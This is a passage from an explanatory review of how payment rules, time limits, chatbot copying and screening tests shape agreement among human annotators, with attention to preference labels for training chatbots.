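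The reward for effort shrinks as opinion becomes more divided. If people split evenly over two answers, someone who reads both carefully and reports honestly will match a peer half the time, the same as if they had tossed a coin. With the 70–30 split, honest readers match 58% of the time on average, while someone who skips the reading and guesses the popular answer matches 70% of the time. Output agreement therefore encourages people to read carefully when careful readers would agree, but to guess when they wouldn't.

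### Fourteen incentive schemes for rating a website

Shaw, Horton and Chen ran the best-known test comparing agreement-based incentives with the alternatives. About 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about the content of a single website, each under one of fourteen schemes that offered social or financial incentives. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had a set of validated answers.

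The two schemes that did best were a threatened penalty for disagreeing with the majority and the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays workers for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Both made workers think about what others would answer. Lehmann reports that workers in the truth-serum group were more accurate than workers promised a reward for correct answers, and calls the effect highly significant.

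This is good evidence that a promise to compare workers with each other can improve their answers. The researchers ended up paying every worker the maximum, however, so the study doesn't show what such payments do. Workers responded to what they read about the scheme, with only a few cents at stake.

The result also depends on the questions having correct answers. When most workers can find the right answer by looking at a website, trying to match the majority and trying to be right produce the same answer. On a question of taste, a worker with a minority preference has to choose between matching the majority and answering truthfully, and the experiment doesn't show which they would choose.

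### Trick or treat

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested how people behave when they can see exactly how much matching pays. They recruited over 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk, including those in a pilot, and 1,988 played in the main experiment. The payment rules came from peer prediction, which compares people's reports and sets payments so that honesty is an equilibrium.

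The researchers presented the game as a Halloween story. Children visit a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The candies are equally likely to be 20% or 70% M&M's, and the children don't know which. Each child secretly gets one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child according to what the others claim. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy.

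In the first of five treatments, three players stayed together for 20 rounds. The payment in each round depended on the player's claim and that of one randomly chosen partner:

| | Partner claims M&M's | Partner claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If everyone told the truth, a player could expect $0.91 per round. If everyone always claimed gummy bears, each would get $1.20, and if everyone always claimed M&M's, each would get $1.50. The clown would learn nothing about the house in either case. By the end, all three players were always claiming M&M's in about 46% of games. A third of the players always claimed M&M's from the start, and another third switched to doing so during the game. About 15% were honest throughout, and everyone was honest by the end in only 5% of games.

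The second treatment used plain output agreement, which paid $1.50 for a match and $0.10 otherwise. Honest players would have matched 63% of the time. The payments favored neither candy, but 36% of games ended with everyone always claiming gummy bears. Players explained in the exit survey that they had coordinated on gummy bears because these were slightly more likely to turn up, at 55%. The more common experience became the standard answer, as A does in the 70–30 example.

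Honesty was an equilibrium in this treatment, but one partner who always claimed gummy bears could make lying the better choice. A player holding M&M's who told the truth would match an honest partner 59% of the time. If one of the two partners was honest and the other always claimed gummy bears, the player would match 29% of the time by telling the truth and 71% of the time by lying.

Gao and colleagues then tried to remove the incentive to coordinate by putting players in groups of four and basing each player's payment on the other three players' claims. In the third treatment, players could no longer do well by all making the same claim. In the fourth, doing so paid only $0.15, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. Both rules largely stopped players from coordinating on a single claim, but no game in either treatment ended with everyone being honest. Only 20% of players in the third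 treatment and 16% in the fourth were honest throughout.

In the fifth treatment, participants played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them were honest throughout, though they had nothing to gain by it.

### Why the experiments differ

Shaw and colleagues found that comparing workers with their peers improved their answers, while Gao and colleagues found that it made people less honest. Much of the difference probably comes from how much effort an honest answer took. Players in the candy game already knew which candy they had, so a payment rule couldn't make them better informed and could only give them a reason to lie. Workers judging a website had to read it, and expecting to be compared with others may have made them read more carefully. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better when honesty takes more effort than strategic behavior.

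The candy game also made coordination easy. Players saw the payment table, stayed with the same partners for many rounds and could see a summary of the others' past claims. The website raters had no repeated rounds in which to settle on an answer. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, cite another experiment, by Faltings, Pu and Tran, in which simple scoring encouraged effort and workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that the large number of possible answers made coordination harder.

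Preference labeling resembles each experiment in some ways. Comparing two long answers takes effort, as judging the website did. But there are often only two labels, annotators may work on similar pairs for weeks, and a vendor that scores them by agreement gives them a chance to learn which labels match. Paying for agreement would probably make annotators check facts more carefully, but also make them follow the expected majority on questions of taste. Neither experiment tests the effect on questions of taste, since both used questions with correct answers. The closest evidence is the experiment on emotion labels, in which the wording of the bonus affected agreement on difficult tweets.

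### Truth serums

Researchers have designed several rules to correct the faults of output agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) groups output agreement with the Bayesian Truth Serum as methods that can elicit truthful subjective reports, but the two methods treat minority views very differently.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, asks annotators which answer they prefer and what share of others they think will choose each answer. It pays them for accurate predictions, and gives their own choice $k$ the score

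$$\log \frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

where $x_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$ and $y_k$ is the geometric average of the shares that people predicted. An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected, even if few chose it.

This can favor honesty because people's own views affect their predictions. Suppose people who prefer A expect 25% of others to prefer B, and people who prefer B expect 40%. Someone who prefers B then thinks B's true share is about 40%, but that the average prediction will be only about 30%, since most of the people predicting prefer A. They expect B to be more common than predicted and A to be less common, so they do best by reporting B, even though they think most people prefer A.

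The rule assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and revises them in the same way, but Lehmann notes that published datasets often show people starting with very different beliefs. The original version also needs a large group because it compares predictions with actual shares, but a preference dataset may have only three to five labels per pair. Later versions work with two or three people but are more complicated.

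The Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues asks only for the label. It pays for a match, but pays more if the label is rare:

$$\text{payment} = \frac{C}{R(\text{label})} \text{ for a match, and 0 otherwise}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $R$ is the share of earlier reports that gave the same label. Suppose the annotator who prefers B thinks there is a 36.4% chance that a peer does too. With $C = 1$ and earlier reports divided 70–30 in favor of A, the expected payment is 0.364/0.3, or 1.21, for reporting B and 0.636/0.7, or 0.91, for reporting A. The annotator now expects to earn more by reporting honestly, even though most peers prefer A. This works as long as the annotator's own preference raises the probability of B by a larger proportion than that of A, a weaker condition that Faltings and colleagues call "self-predicting".

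The company must also have a good estimate of what annotators believed before they saw the item, and annotators must not collude. If they all agreed to report B, each would earn 3.33 until the company updated the shares. Faltings and colleagues assume that each person takes part only once, but data vendors employ the same annotators repeatedly. Lehmann cites two trials of versions of the rule, one with students grading each other and one with online workers reporting on themselves. Both found a slight but significant improvement in data quality, though it isn't clear that participants understood how the rule worked.

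Neither serum can make honesty strictly more profitable than lying when everyone knows exactly what share of people holds each opinion. If it is common knowledge that 30% of people prefer B, annotators learn nothing about other people's tastes from their own. Those who prefer A and those who prefer B then expect the same labels from their peers, so under any rule based only on labels, both groups expect the same payment for a given report. Faltings and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that no rule of their type can reward honesty for every possible set of beliefs.

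In this case, such a rule can at best make everyone indifferent about what they report. The Peer Truth Serum does this, since 0.7/0.7 and 0.3/0.3 both equal 1. Flat pay does too, and is far easier to explain. Indifference might be good enough, since most of the flat-pay players in the candy game were honest without being rewarded for it, but it gives nobody a reason to read the answers.

In most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers tell people that honesty will earn them the most but don't explain how the scoring works, so they don't test the rule itself. Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method". It often succeeds, including on questions about values. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to go through with their donations gave 44% of their earnings. People who answered hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had received the message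 about honesty.

A message like this might encourage annotators to report unpopular preferences, but only while they believe it. It may not be true, because honesty maximizes expected payment only if other people are honest and the rule's assumptions hold. Lehmann calls the evidence for these rules "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

### Scoring agreement across several items

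Another fix compares annotators across several items. In a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh, two annotators label some of the same items and some different ones. The company pays them based on how often they match on the shared items, minus how often they would be expected to match given how frequently each used each label on the other items. This difference is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. Two annotators who always choose the left answer match every time, but the expected rate is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

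Shnayder and colleagues compared such rules in a simulation based on 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. Simulated assessors gradually moved to whichever strategies paid more. Under output agreement, they often all ended up giving the same grade without looking at the work, and in some simpler examples this happened even though at least half had started out honest. Honesty survived from a much wider range of starting points under a multi-item rule that rewards combinations of grades that tend to occur together. The simulation treated the grades students actually gave as honest, and its assessors could choose from only a few strategies.

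Those strategies did not include following a cue in the item, and multi-item scoring is as blind to such cues as kappa is. Suppose that opinion on every pair divides 70–30, and that the popular answer is on the left half the time. The scores would be:

| What annotators do | Matches on shared items | Expected matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the left answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Report their own preference | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
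| Choose the answer they recognize as popular | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Choosing the popular answer pays annotators over six times as much as answering honestly. The proofs that honesty pays best don't cover this case, because they assume that annotators have only their own view to base an answer on, when in practice annotators can also see which answer is longer.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for comparisons, including those used in RLHF. Suppose a request has three answers, X, Y and Z, and an annotator reports preferring X to Y. The rule adds to their pay if a second annotator prefers Z to Y, and subtracts from it if a third prefers Z to X. If X really is better than Y, a typical third answer is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. Annotators who label at random earn nothing on average.

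The rule depends on annotators having similar tastes. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for judging the quality of language model answers, but say it may fail where preferences are polarized, as in politics. If one of three annotators likes new technology and the other two prefer whatever is familiar and cheap, the first may earn more by misreporting their preference.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women, selected by age, region and time spent on the task so that their tastes would be reasonably consistent. Over 75% of the women would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. In further tests, the rule also worked with less similar groups. But the researchers compared honest answers with random ones, and someone with unusual tastes would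 be more tempted to report the popular ranking than to answer at random.

How a company uses the scores can also undo a rule's guarantee. Most of these rules ensure only that honesty gives the highest average score, if others are honest too. But an annotator who gets a bonus for passing a cutoff, or loses the job for falling below one, wants the best chance of clearing it, and a strategy other than honesty may offer that. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, find that no existing rule avoids this problem without strong assumptions. They propose a rule that avoids it when there are two possible views, and prove that honesty then gives the best chance of reaching any given score.

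### When views are finer than the labels

Most of this theory assumes that annotators have as many possible views as there are labels. But an annotator may find an answer slightly or very worrying and have only "harmful" and "acceptable" to choose from. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that output agreement can then fail even if annotators have similar views.

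In the main example, each annotator's assessment of an item is the sum of two numbers, one shared by all annotators and one specific to that annotator. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company asks annotators to answer "high" if their assessment is above a threshold and "low" otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an annotator's assessment is 0.11, so under the instructions they should report "high". Part of that assessment is probably specific to the annotator, so their best guess of a peer's assessment is half of it, 0.055. They give the peer only a 48% chance of being above the threshold, so "low" is more likely to match the peer's report. The same is true for every annotator whose assessment is between 0.1 and 0.2.

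As these people switch to "low", the threshold annotators actually use rises, and people with slightly higher assessments have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone reports "low" about everything. A threshold that starts below zero falls until everyone reports "high". A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts it moving toward one of the extremes. Agreement rises from about 67% at a threshold of zero to 100% at either extreme.

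By this analysis, a company that pays annotators to match one another and asks them to flag only clearly harmful answers could end up with annotators who flag nothing. The company would meanwhile see agreement improve. The analysis is theoretical, and real annotators may not calculate the odds so carefully, but they could drift the same way just by learning which labels earn a bonus.

Multi-item scoring does better in this model because, under some reasonable conditions, "always low" is no longer a stable outcome. But annotators will often stick to only one threshold, which depends on how their assessments are distributed. If a company's guidelines set a different threshold, annotators would move away from it. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits in a version of the Bayesian Truth Serum.

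They propose asking annotators for finer ratings, such as low, medium and high, scoring annotators on those, and converting the ratings to two labels afterwards. In their example, this gives the company more thresholds to choose from. Some preference interfaces already ask how much better one answer is than the other, so the company would mainly need to score annotators on these ratings before converting the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected".

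## Time limits and output quotas

Carefully comparing two chatbot answers can take several minutes. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent an average of 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult request. At that pace, they would finish fewer than nine comparisons an hour.

A company that wants labels faster can cap the time for each item, require a number of items per hour, or pay per item, which gives annotators a reason to hurry. A cap most affects the items that need the most reading. Under a quota of 30 comparisons an hour, annotators have an average of two minutes per pair, but they can spend six minutes on one pair if they rush others. If the company also rewards agreement, they have little reason to spend that extra time on a contested pair. This last point is a guess, because none of the experiments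 below imposed an hourly quota.

### How haste can lower or raise agreement

Like low effort in general, haste may add random mistakes, which lower agreement, or make annotators lean on the same visible cue, which can raise it. A standard model from psychology, the drift-diffusion model, produces both effects. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for two options and chooses once the evidence for either one reaches a threshold $a$. If reading favors answer A at an average rate $v$, and the noise has a standard size, then

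$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry curve with $2va$ in place of the gap in scores. People in a hurry decide on less evidence, so their threshold is lower. If unhurried annotators choose A 90% of the time, halving the threshold reduces this to 75%, and agreement between two annotators falls from 82% to 62.5%. A reward model trained on the hurried labels would learn a score gap half as large.

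Now suppose that reading favors neither answer, but annotators see at a glance that one is longer and start with evidence $z$ in its favor. Then

$$P(\text{choose the longer answer}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2a}$$

With $z = 0.3$ and $a = 1$, annotators choose the longer answer 65% of the time. Halving the threshold raises this to 80% and raises agreement from 54.5% to 68%. Agreement also rises, from 53% to 67%, if the annotators have opposing views, with $v = 0.5$ for half of them and $-0.5$ for the rest. The numbers are invented, but they show that the same time limit could lower agreement on clear pairs and raise it on contested ones.

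In the model, a fast label may reflect a strong preference rather than carelessness, because strong preferences reach the threshold sooner. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people decided faster when they strongly preferred one option. A vendor that discards the fastest labels may therefore lose some of the clearest preferences.

### Time limits on judging documents

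The most detailed experiments on time limits come from research on search engines, where people rate how relevant a document is to a search topic. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reports that time limits improved the quality of these ratings, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full.

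In the first experiment, workers in the United States and India rated 40 documents with no time limit. Half of the ratings took about 13 seconds or less. The researchers took the majority vote for each document and compared it with earlier ratings by trained assessors on a four-level scale. Kappa was 0.50 for the American workers and 0.47 for the Indian workers.

The second experiment used different documents, which disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds. Workers could answer before or after the document disappeared. For American workers, kappa with the assessors was 0.52 at 15 seconds and 0.39 at 3 seconds. It was only 0.43 at 30 seconds, but those documents always came first, when workers were still learning the task.

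The third experiment therefore reused the original 40 documents and kept each worker's time limit the same for every document. With a 15-second cap, kappa was 0.49 for American workers and 0.50 for Indian workers, and with a 30-second cap it was 0.47 and 0.48. These values are nearly the same as those with no limit.

The clear improvement came in the fourth experiment, where workers could answer only after the document disappeared. The researchers also kept the total viewing time per document at about 150 seconds, so they collected 25 ratings at the shortest display time and three at the longest. The last column of the table gives agreement among the workers themselves as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between documents rather than between raters.

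| Display time (seconds) | Ratings per document | Kappa with assessors, US workers | Kappa with assessors, Indian workers | Agreement among workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 7.9 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 13.7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
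| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Maddalena interprets the peak at 25 to 30 seconds as a benefit of limiting time, but the improvement may have come from slowing workers down. A fixed display time is a minimum as well as a maximum. Most workers in the first experiment had moved on well before 30 seconds, so a 30-second display made them look for longer than they would have chosen. If slowing down caused the improvement, that would also explain why a cap alone had so little effect.

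Agreement among workers rose unevenly from 0.28 at 6 seconds to 0.41 at 50 seconds. This fits the idea that haste adds random error, and there is no sign that hurried workers were taking the same shortcut. Workers agreed with each other most at 50 seconds, the longest display time, but American workers' agreement with the assessors was close to its lowest there. That could easily be noise, since each document had only three ratings at 50 seconds, but it shows that the two kinds of agreement need not rise and fall together.

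The best time limit probably depends on the task. In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018), people judged documents within 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and the quality of their judgments did not differ significantly between the three limits. They did as well or better when they saw a paragraph-long excerpt instead of the whole document. One paragraph may be enough to tell whether a document is about carbon monoxide poisoning, but a preference between two chatbot answers can depend on a single false sentence near the end of one.

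### Images shown for a tenth of a second

Lim and colleagues used much shorter limits. They asked 30 people to identify which of ten breeds of dog appeared in each of 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds, depending on the group, and participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. Average accuracy was 88% at 100 milliseconds, 98% at 1,000 and 96% at 2,500. The slight drop at 2,500 may be due to boredom, since four of the ten people in that group complained that they had to wait too long.

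The researchers then drew three participants at a time from each group and kept only the photographs on which the three reached a two-thirds majority. On average, 161 photographs passed this test at 100 milliseconds, 212 at 1,000 and 203 at 2,500. The majority labels on these photographs were at least 99.5% accurate in every group.

So haste lowered agreement, and the mistakes were mostly scattered. If hurried participants had all confused the same breeds, more photographs would have passed with the wrong label. Two people guessing at random among ten possible answers match only a tenth of the time. When there are only two answers, as with preference labels, they match half the time, so a majority vote lets more mistakes through.

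The filter also changed what was left in the dataset. Photographs in which the dog looked small were especially hard at 100 milliseconds, when accuracy was 69%, compared with 95% at 1,000 milliseconds. Lim and colleagues suggest showing such photographs again for longer. A developer who applied the same filter to preference labels would lose contested pairs as well as hard ones. Extra time would not make people with different values agree on the contested pairs.

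### When annotators set their own pace

Workers on a piece rate choose their own speed, so differences between fast and slow work may be due to the workers or the items as much as to haste. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, analyzed over 23,000 judgments of whether a web link matched a name in a news article. Workers earned one cent per judgment. Overall, the judgments were less accurate when workers were very quick or very slow.

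The pattern did not hold across individual items. Among 13 links with enough data, workers who took longer were significantly more accurate on three, significantly less accurate on two, and neither clearly more nor less accurate on the rest. "Switzerland" is easy to match at a glance, but "Southern Avenue" could mean many places, so a worker may need to open the link to check. A single minimum time for a whole project would therefore flag some workers who were right to answer quickly.

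Researchers can't easily repeat this analysis on preference labels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets do not record how long each choice took, although recording it would require very little extra equipment.

### Why these results may not carry over to contested items

When an item has a correct answer, a buyer can make up for rushed work by collecting more labels, because scattered mistakes cancel out and the majority converges on that answer. This is why, among the American workers, 25 six-second ratings could do about as well as a handful of slower ones.

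On a contested pair, adding labels from hurried annotators can make the majority less likely to match what careful annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of careful annotators would prefer the shorter answer, but haste shifts the labels so that 60% favor the longer one. A majority of five hurried annotators would pick the longer answer 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 would pick it 85% of the time. The buyer would see a more stable result as labels were added, even though most careful annotators would prefer the shorter answer.

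The experiments also measured quality against a fixed standard, and preference labels have no comparable one. Even for document relevance, the standard is partly a matter of judgment. Maddalena reports a kappa of 0.55 to 0.77 between two sets of trained assessors, depending on how the researchers converted between their scales.

Haste can also change the standard that people apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the wording of the rule than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. An annotator applying a written guideline under time pressure might go by its general purpose and miss an exception in the text. If all annotators did this, they could agree as often as they would without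 time pressure while applying a different rule.

No published experiment appears to have given randomly chosen annotators more or less time to compare chatbot answers and then checked whether they favor longer or more fluent ones. The existing evidence shows only that length and fluency are cues annotators could use. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in several languages, human raters slightly favored the longer answer, and more so as the difference in length grew to about 100 words. Annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. Some of this may be a real preference for detail.

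*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. It also cites evidence that the opening of an answer disproportionately affects people's choices. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 120 words in 30 seconds, so a tight limit could leave annotators time for little more than the openings and overall look of two long answers. A shared shortcut under time pressure is therefore more plausible here than it was for dog photographs, which participants could take in at a glance.

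Removing a time limit would not guarantee careful reading. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

### Asking a chatbot for the answer

Annotators in a hurry can also copy labels from a colleague or another source instead of judging the items themselves. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, kappa among the three annotators was 0.98 for tweets they had all labeled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 for tweets they had labeled more than a day apart. The first group had 901 tweets, so the annotators must have worked through long stretches of the data at the same time. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could have talked if they worked side by side. They may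 also have been fresher when they labeled these tweets, since agreement fell as the project went on and exams approached.

A chatbot is a more convenient source, because an annotator can paste in both answers and ask which is better. Research on undisclosed chatbot use began with writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarize a medical abstract and trained a classifier to recognize text written by ChatGPT. They estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier correctly labeled all five as human.

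In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, a larger follow-up on the research platform Prolific, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of summaries came from chatbots. Asking workers directly not to use one, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. The chatbot summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones (40% compared with 31%) but were much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the human summaries.

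These early estimates came from a task that the researchers had chosen because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Later work is mixed:

- *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those run after 2022.
- Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 said they had noticed chatbot use. Of these, 28 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign and 14 mentioned close similarity between workers.
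- *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) has the broadest data. Its researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions. As the title indicates, they found AI assistance to be rare, although buyers routinely approved the work when it occurred.

The last study deserves the most weight because it covers more than 127,000 studies and observes chatbot use directly. It may still miss some use, since people who cheat often are probably less willing to donate their chat histories, and workers can use chatbots other than ChatGPT. None of these studies measured how often annotators consult a chatbot when labeling preferences, or varied the time they had. A quota or a piece rate would seem to encourage chatbot use, while a display that vanishes after a few seconds would make it difficult.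 In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), suggestions displayed by the task itself did not make annotators faster.

Labels from chatbots tend to be more uniform than labels from people. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with each other on over 90% of 300 preference pairs, while human annotators agreed on just under 80%. But a few annotators copying from chatbots would hardly change average agreement. If people match each other and the chatbots 80% of the time, and chatbots match each other 90% of the time, overall agreement rises only from 80% to 81% when 30% of annotators copy. The effect can be larger on contested pairs. If opinion divides 60 to 40 and the chatbots all give the majority answer, the same share of copying raises agreement from 52% to 60%.

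Measuring how often annotators agree is a poor way to find those who copy from a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each labeled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 were more closely related to an expert's labels than the two experts' labels were to each other. A vendor that rewards agreement could therefore rate an annotator who copies from GPT-4 above a careful expert.

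The researchers then replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They scored each annotator and calculated how often a randomly chosen real annotator would outscore a randomly chosen cheat. When they scored by simple agreement, the real annotator came out ahead 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure was 40% or less, so the cheats tended to score higher than the real annotators.

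Zhang and colleagues propose that the buyer get its own labels from a chatbot, group the items by those labels and use multi-item scoring within each group. Annotators who only repeat the chatbot gain little, because their labels add no information beyond the grouping. This method scored the real annotator higher 85% of the time. It works best when the buyer uses the same model as the cheats, and it assumes that they copy without looking at the items first. Someone who reads each pair and uses a chatbot only for the close calls could get around it, and copying creates the most agreement on those pairs.

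## Qualification tests, hidden test questions and removal of annotators

Companies often select annotators in several stages. A platform may show a job only to workers whose past buyers approved nearly all their work. Applicants may then take an entry test, which often includes a question that anyone who reads it should get right (an attention check). During the work, the company can mix in gold questions, which are test items with preset answers. It may drop annotators who do badly on these or who often disagree with others, and sometimes it deletes their existing labels.

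Any of these stages can remove people who aren't reading, which makes agreement among the remaining annotators better evidence of shared judgment. But they can also raise agreement by removing people who read carefully and disagree with whoever wrote the answer key.

### Approval ratings

Amazon Mechanical Turk tracks the number and percentage of each worker's tasks that buyers have approved. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) tested whether these two figures predict good work. The study recruited workers with 15 combinations of the figures to do two tasks with known answers. In one, 216 workers marked every mention of two particular people or things in a short document. In the other, 224 rated how positive or negative ten passages were.

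Workers with approval ratings below 99% did consistently poorly on both tasks. On the first, fewer than a quarter of them reached an acceptable score. The number of approved tasks mattered less. Among workers with ratings of 99% or more, those with more experience did better on the first task, but on the second the least and most experienced did best. Self-selection may explain some of the pattern on the first task, because 657 workers opened that task and returned it, and more of them came from the groups that did well.

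This is decent evidence that a high rating filters out poor work when a task has correct answers. But an approval rating records only whether earlier buyers accepted a worker's labels, not why. A worker with 1,000 finished tasks can have only ten rejections before their rating drops below 99%. If some of those buyers automatically approved only the work that matched the majority, a worker who often disagreed on contested items could lose access to later jobs. Kummerfeld notes that strict rating requirements leave workers more exposed to buyers who reject work unfairly.

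Many buyers also require 5,000 approved tasks. Kummerfeld estimates from workers' online posts that this takes about two and a quarter months of mostly badly paid work. Workers who qualify have therefore had a lot of practice working out what buyers will accept.

### What attention checks remove

A good attention check has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences in several countries, used such checks for 9.4% of its training tasks. In one example, the request is for an essay for a high school science project. One answer is an essay and the others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke, so people who disagree about politics, manners and religion can still all choose the essay.

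In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) measured how much a check like this changes agreement. They wanted to find reliable Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries of articles. All 200 applicants had approval ratings of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Each applicant judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary was grammatical and whether it captured the most important information. The last task included a highlighted instruction to ignore the questions and select particular answers.

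Sixty-two of the 200 failed this check, despite their excellent ratings. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.25 across four rounds of applicants, and 0.41 without those who failed. Most of this increase is probably genuine, since someone who misses a highlighted instruction probably hasn't read the summary carefully either.

Careless workers can also do a lot of damage if nobody catches them early. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about what online shoppers intend to buy, excluded workers who kept choosing the same option. One of them had picked option B on 5,540 of 7,644 items. Repeatedly choosing one option is weaker evidence of carelessness than failing to follow an instruction, because an annotator with strict standards might, for example, honestly mark most answers as harmful.

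### When the answer key takes a side

Some entry tests check knowledge. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of how much people learn from videos about research papers, required annotators to answer seven of ten background questions correctly before judging a video. The questions covered concepts needed to understand the paper, so failing them was a good reason to exclude someone.

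*D2VBench* (2026), a dataset of everyday value dilemmas, required annotators to label 50 examples and reach a kappa above 0.75 with its preset answers. It also required "no obvious value biases" and let trainees repeat the practice tasks until their labels were consistent enough. When an example is a real dilemma, applicants can fail because their priorities differ from those in the preset answers, or pass by learning those priorities.

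Many tests fall in between. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators searched political tweets for arguments that leave something unstated. Before the main work, an expert reviewed their trial labels and corrected systematic errors to align their judgments. People's politics may affect what they think an argument leaves out, even though recognizing an incomplete argument isn't a political opinion.

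The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much a short test can change agreement. Suppose 70% of applicants give the key's answer on contested items with probability 0.9. The other 30% have different values and give it with probability 0.4. The company asks five such questions and admits anyone who matches the key on at least four. An applicant who gives the key's answer with probability $p$ passes with probability

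$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

About 92% of the first group and 9% of the second are admitted, so the second group's share falls from 30% of applicants to about 4% of those admitted.

Before the test, a randomly chosen applicant gives the key's answer 75% of the time, so two applicants agree with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or about 0.63. Admitted annotators give the key's answer 88% of the time, which raises expected agreement to 0.79 even though nobody has changed their mind.

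| Pass mark | Applicants admitted | Second group's share of those admitted | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 30% | 0.63 |
| 3 of 5 | 79% | 12% | 0.73 |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 4% | 0.79 |
| 5 of 5 | 42% | 1% | 0.81 |

Correcting for chance doesn't remove this effect. When the answers are shuffled, kappa calculated on the position of the chosen answer rises from 0.25 with no test to 0.58 with a pass mark of four. A reward model trained on the admitted annotators' labels would also learn a score gap of about 2.0 between the two answers, compared with 1.1 if it were trained on all applicants' labels.

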